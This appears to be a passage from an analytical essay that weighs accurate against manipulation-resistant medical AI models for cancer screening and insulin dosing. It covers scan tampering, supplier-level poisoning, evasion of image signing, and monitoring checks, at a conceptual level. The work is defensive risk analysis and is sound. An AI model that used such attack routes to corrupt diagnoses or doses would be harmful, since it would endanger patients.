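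Somebody who profits from follow-up tests would alter healthy patients' scans to look positive. If A misreads 80% of the altered scans that it would otherwise have read correctly, altering 1% of healthy patients' scans adds 68 false positives, which do as much harm as about 8 missed cases. Altering 1% of sick patients' scans adds fewer than 4 missed cases. Although each false positive does less harm than a missed case, altering healthy patients' scans does more harm in total because there are 19 times as many healthy patients as sick ones.

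### A compromise of the whole system

Scans might go unaltered for years until an attacker gets into the scan archive and alters every sick patient's scan for months. Suppose such an attack has a 5% chance of happening each year and lasts six months, so that it alters the scans of half of that year's sick patients.

| Cases found in a year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 450 | 430 |
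| Half-year compromise | 270 | 387 |
| Expected, with a 5% chance of compromise | 441 | 428 |

With one compromise in 20 years, Model A still finds about 13 more cases a year on average than Model B. A hospital that chose B would find 20 fewer cases in each of the 19 ordinary years, or 380 fewer in total, and 117 more in the year of the compromise. The two models would find the same number of cases on average if the yearly chance of compromise were 14.6%, or about one every seven years.

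That result depends on how quickly the hospital notices a compromise. If one began about once every 20 years of normal operation but lasted two years, the archive would be compromised about 9% of the time, and B would find more cases on average.

### What the expected count omits

Net benefit counts every missed case equally, whoever the patient is. Suppose an attacker alters a scan to harm one particular woman who has the disease. A then has an 18% chance of detecting the disease, and B has a 69% chance. The attack lowers A's expected number of detected cases by less than one, so it hardly affects the comparison, although it may determine whether she lives. A hospital that treats politicians or witnesses in criminal trials could use B for them even if A is better for everyone else, or have a second radiologist read their scans.

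The expected count is also the same whether errors are spread over many years or happen all at once. Abtahi and colleagues project that one poisoned model from a supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions. Suppose 100 hospitals like this one use model A. If each has an independent 5% chance per year of a half-year compromise, about five are compromised each year, and together they miss 900 extra cases. If the attack comes through the supplier, all 100 are compromised in the same year, on average once in 20 years, and they miss 18,000 extra cases. The average is 900 a year either way, but 18,000 delayed diagnoses from a single attack could overwhelm the clinics that have to treat those patients.

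If the hospital discovers a compromise late, patients whose disease A missed go untreated while it progresses, and the hospital can no longer rely on the results it has already given. During half a year of compromise, A would mark 4,480 of 5,000 patients negative, and 205 of those 4,480 (4.6%) would be ill, compared with 0.6% of negatives normally. Unless the hospital can tell which scans were altered, it has to recall all 4,480 patients.

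Choosing B would barely reduce the number of people the hospital has to recall. It would leave 78 ill patients among its negatives instead of 205, but the hospital would still have to recall 4,353 people to find them. A reliable log of file changes would reduce that number much more. If the hospital doesn't know when the compromise began, it also has to doubt results from before that half-year.

### Choosing when nobody knows q

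No hospital knows what share of its patients will have their data manipulated, and the published record is too incomplete to estimate it. A hospital could choose between a more accurate model and a more manipulation-resistant one by expected value, by the worst case, or by the break-even point.

According to Vickers and colleagues, classical decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, however small its advantage. Both models' counts fall in a straight line as q rises, so only the average of q matters. A manager who thinks there is a 90% chance of no manipulation and a 10% chance that q is 50% should expect an average q of 5% and choose A. A colleague who put the chance of manipulation at 20% would expect an average of 10% and choose B. The rule uses all the available information, but it needs a probability of manipulation, which the manager may have little basis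 for estimating.

A worst-case rule picks the option that does best under the most damaging manipulation considered possible, so it doesn't require probabilities. If q could be anything up to 100%, a hospital following the rule would reject both models, because clinicians alone find 375 cases while B finds 344 and A finds 90. The hospital would then find at least 55 fewer cases in every year without an attack, and an attack may never happen.

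If the upper limit on q is 30%, the rule favors B, which would still find 404 cases. If the limit is 5%, it favors A. Because the choice depends on the limit, somebody has to justify that limit with a threat model. A milder rule compares each option with the best option for the actual value of q. The largest shortfall is 285 cases for A, 75 for clinicians alone and 31 for B, so a manager who mainly wants to avoid a serious mistake would choose B.

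With a break-even rule, the hospital first calculates how many sick patients' scans would have to be altered each year for the two options to perform equally well. Here the number is 37, so staff need to judge only whether somebody could plausibly alter that many. If they are confident that the real number is far lower, they can choose A without estimating it. If they aren't, the rule doesn't settle the choice, but they know to investigate how many scans somebody could alter.

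Break-even seems the best starting point, because it relies on a judgment that hospital staff can make. But it omits the same things as the expected count, so the hospital should also check whether it could tolerate the bad year. Finding only 270 cases in that year, when clinicians alone would have found 375, might be unacceptable even if A is better on average.

### Whether every model needs an attack test

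Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests of resistance to attack, including data poisoning, before a medical AI product goes on sale. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that regulators assess resilience to attack, in a 2019 *Science* article. One argument for testing is that the hospital could not have calculated the 7.3% tie without knowing how many detections each model loses. Unlike hardening, testing does not reduce accuracy, and a supplier can run the test once for all its customers.

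However, testing takes time, and for each month that the hospital waits for A, its clinicians miss about six cases that A would have found. According to AuntMinnie's *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, the 2019 article also warns of getting locked into "inaccurate threat models and unwieldy regulatory structures". Requiring suppliers to publish their threat model and results would carry less of that risk than setting a fixed pass mark.

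Others would match protection to the threat. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual attack tests cover many changes that would never occur in practice. They propose testing each use against its own list of realistic problems. For a program that drafts MRI reports, the tests would cover scanners from the four leading manufacturers, common image artefacts and typing errors in the instructions. Xian and colleagues consider it sufficient to focus on problems that people commonly expect in use, though they say such tests can overlap with attack tests.

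It makes sense to weigh hardening against the size of the threat, because hardening would lose the hospital 20 cases every ordinary year. A small threat is a weaker reason to skip an attack test, because the threat can change while the model is in use. Finlayson and colleagues point out that hospital software is hard to update. By their account, replacing one set of diagnosis codes with the next cost major health centres up to $20 million each and took as long as 15 years. The hospital should therefore judge the threat over the model's working life.

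Researchers who prioritize distribution shift have the strongest evidence that their problem is common. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81% of published external validations of radiology algorithms found lower performance on new data. In about a quarter, the AUC fell by at least 0.10. Mitra and colleagues cite a study in which more than 80% of adverse-event reports for devices that use machine learning concerned problems in capturing data.

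Developers often don't test for such problems. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models (large models that can do many tasks) and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. Developers had tested only 9.8% on data from external sites and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* lists robustness to attacks as one of eight kinds that researchers study. The most common kind, at 27%, is robustness to changes in the input, which are generally accidental.

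If model A's sensitivity at this hospital turned out to be 84% instead of 90%, the model would miss 30 more cases every year. An attacker would have to manipulate the data of 8.3% of sick patients to cause as many additional misses. If B's sensitivity fell only two points, from 86% to 84%, both models would find 420 cases a year without an attack, and B would find more at any level of manipulation. But B's sensitivity could also fall more than A's, since hardened models have not consistently done better at new hospitals.

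A hospital with time for only one test should therefore try both models on its own recent scans. A loss of accuracy in a new setting is more likely than an attack, and the staff can measure it. But this test doesn't measure how the models handle manipulated scans, so the hospital should ask the supplier for attack results before relying on a negative result. It should pay for hardening only if q could plausibly exceed the value at which the two models tie.

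### Who can reach each input

A hospital can begin by listing every input to the model, everyone who could change it and what each person might gain from a wrong prediction. The list should include suppliers and connected equipment. Mitra and colleagues note that an attacker could target MammoScreen, a breast cancer detection product, through the server that stores a hospital's images. Patients using d-Nav, a program that predicts insulin doses, can type in their glucose readings or have a meter send them through the cloud.

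The hospital can use this list to put an upper limit on q. Suppose the only person with a motive to hide disease works for an insurer and handles 5% of the hospital's scans, spread evenly over sick and healthy patients. He can manipulate the scans of at most about 5% of sick patients, which is below the 7.3% tie, so the hospital can choose A. An administrator who can write to the whole archive has no such limit. Removing that access may help more than changing the model, and it usually doesn't reduce accuracy.

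### What an independent test would catch

The hospital should then ask how it would learn that a prediction was wrong. A false positive leads to a follow-up test that will usually expose the error, but a false negative may go unnoticed until the patient becomes seriously ill.

Finlayson and colleagues note that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones to detect whether it came from someone else. This comparison would not detect a slight alteration to the patient's own image.

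Abtahi and colleagues propose checking for disagreement between the current model, its earlier versions and other suppliers' models, though this check has not been validated. Some disagreement is normal, and they say that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. They would therefore look for changes in the pattern of disagreement, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients.

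A simpler check is to have a radiologist read a random 5% of the scans that A marks negative, or about 430 a year. If she detects 75% of the disease in those scans, she would normally find a missed case about every six months, but more than one a month during a full compromise. If this led the hospital to discover the compromise after three months instead of six, A would find 360 cases that year instead of 270.

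The check works only if the altered scans still look abnormal to her. It would also miss most attacks on a single patient, because that patient's scan has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample.

### How much authority the model has

An error does more harm if the system can act on it without a person's approval. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* recommends stronger safeguards for higher-risk decisions, such as human review or limiting the model to an assisting role. For AI agents that choose tests or carry out several steps, Baydili and colleagues call for limits on what the agent may do, auditable records, ways to recover from errors and a way to hand decisions to a person.

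A hospital should judge a model's authority by how the model is used, not by how the supplier describes it. The model is only advisory if a radiologist reads every scan before seeing its answer. But if the hospital sends her only the scans the model marks positive, the model's answer is final for the other 86% of patients. Requiring a doctor's signature may not help much, since clinicians in experiments often accepted wrong advice.

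### Whether signed images cost less than hardening

Once the hospital knows where the exposure is, it can compare hardening the model with adding protection outside it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash of each image as soon as they create the image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The hospital can recalculate the hash before the model runs and compare it with the stored one. To prevent an attacker from replacing both the image and its hash, the device can sign the hash with a secret key.

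Vickers and colleagues describe a way to include the burden of a test in net benefit, and it also works for a security check. They ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. If a hospital would sign and check 2,000 scans to find one more case, the burden is 1/2,000 per patient, or 5 cases per 10,000 patients.

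Suppose signing also prevents three quarters of manipulations. After subtracting the burden, the comparison becomes:

| Option | Net cases per 10,000 patients | At q = 0% | At q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 450 − 360q | 450 | 378 |
| Model B | 430 − 86q | 430 | 413 |
| Model A with signed images | 445 − 90q | 445 | 427 |
| Model B with signed images | 425 − 21.5q | 425 | 421 |

Let q be the share of sick patients whose images somebody would manipulate if they were unsigned. Signing is worthwhile for A once q exceeds 1.9%, and A with signed images does better than B with unsigned images at every value of q. Once signing is in place, hardening is worthwhile only if q exceeds 29%. That is four times the value at which A and B tie without signing, because only a quarter of the manipulations still succeed.

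These results depend on the guess that signing stops three quarters of manipulations. Signing would stop hardly any if the attacker changed what the device records. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a patch on a camera lens, where the device would hash an image that already contained the patch. Signing scans also does not protect against poisoned training data or a tampered model. The hospital should therefore use its list of who can reach each input to estimate what signing would prevent.

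Finlayson and colleagues warn that checking images at every stage would be very expensive, and a small clinic with old equipment may be unable to do it. Hardening the model may be the better choice for such a clinic, particularly if the supplier has already paid for the training and the loss of accuracy is small.

### An advisory imaging tool

Suppose the hospital uses its model only to advise a radiologist. She reads each scan and records her opinion, then sees the model's answer and looks again if it differs from hers. The people who can access the scans include radiographers, IT staff and the supplier. Her reading and the patient's earlier images provide independent checks on the model, which can't order or cancel anything.

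She finds 375 of the 500 cases alone. If we generously assume that the model's misses are independent of hers and that her second look always settles a disagreement correctly, she finds 488 cases with A and 483 with B. If somebody manipulates every sick patient's data, those totals fall to 398 with A and 461 with B.

A and B still tie at 7.3%, because the model now matters only for the quarter of cases that she misses, which reduces every difference between A and B by the same proportion. But choosing the wrong model now does far less harm. Even under complete manipulation, she finds more cases with A than she would alone. For this use, A with signed images and restricted write access seems the better choice, unless the hospital's own tests show that B is more accurate there.

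That advantage disappears if the model's answer leads her to dismiss something she has already seen. The hospital can reduce this risk with a rule that the model's answer may add a finding to her report but never remove one. It should also repeat the assessment if it later uses the model to decide which scans she reads, because that gives the model more authority. It should do the same if an insurer starts to require the model's confirmation before paying, because that gives somebody a financial reason to manipulate the model.

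### An automated dosing system

An automated insulin system uses glucose predictions to control a pump. Mitra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the systems on the market did not use machine learning, but that researchers expected them to soon. The parts often come from different companies. Twiist, approved that year, combines a Deka pump, Tidepool's dosing software and a FreeStyle Libre sensor. An attacker might reach the glucose readings through the sensor, the wireless connection, a phone or a cloud service.

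A finger-prick blood test gives an independent reading, but patients can't take one while they are asleep. The system also acts without a doctor's approval. If it decides on a dose every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day, and an attacker may need only a few of them to be wrong.

Suppose controller A prevents 20 episodes of dangerously low glucose a year per 1,000 patients, compared with manual dosing. Controller B strictly limits insulin per hour and requires a finger-prick test before any unusually large dose. It prevents only 17 episodes, because the extra checks sometimes delay a dose the patient needs, and a late dose may lower glucose too far. If somebody falsifies a patient's readings, the chance of a dangerous episode is 50% with A and 5% with B.

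If m is the share of patients attacked in a year, then

episodes A prevents = 20 − 500m

episodes B prevents = 17 − 50m

The controllers tie at m = 0.67%, or about 7 patients in 1,000. The imaging models tied at a value 11 times higher. Controller A becomes worse than manual dosing when m exceeds 4%, and controller B when m exceeds 34%. The controllers tie at a low value because an attack on one patient can undo the ordinary benefit to many others. This comparison also counts all episodes equally, although an episode that an attacker chooses is more likely to be fatal.

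As with falsified blood results, adversarial training would do little against plausible false readings. Limits outside the model are more useful. Abtahi and colleagues recommend designs whose outputs people can check against known constraints. Their example is Dynasmile, an orthodontic program that reduces video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements. Software could check these for physically impossible results. A dosing system could similarly reject a glucose change too fast to be real, or a dose that would be dangerous whatever the sensor reports.

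The system also needs a safe response when a check fails. If it stops dosing, an attacker who can make a check fail can deprive the patient of insulin. It would limit that harm by sounding an alarm and returning to a dose schedule that her doctor has approved. For insulin dosing, the hospital should require authenticated sensor readings and dose limits from the start, even if it expects attacks to be rare. It should accept that these safeguards make the system slightly less beneficial when there is no attack.
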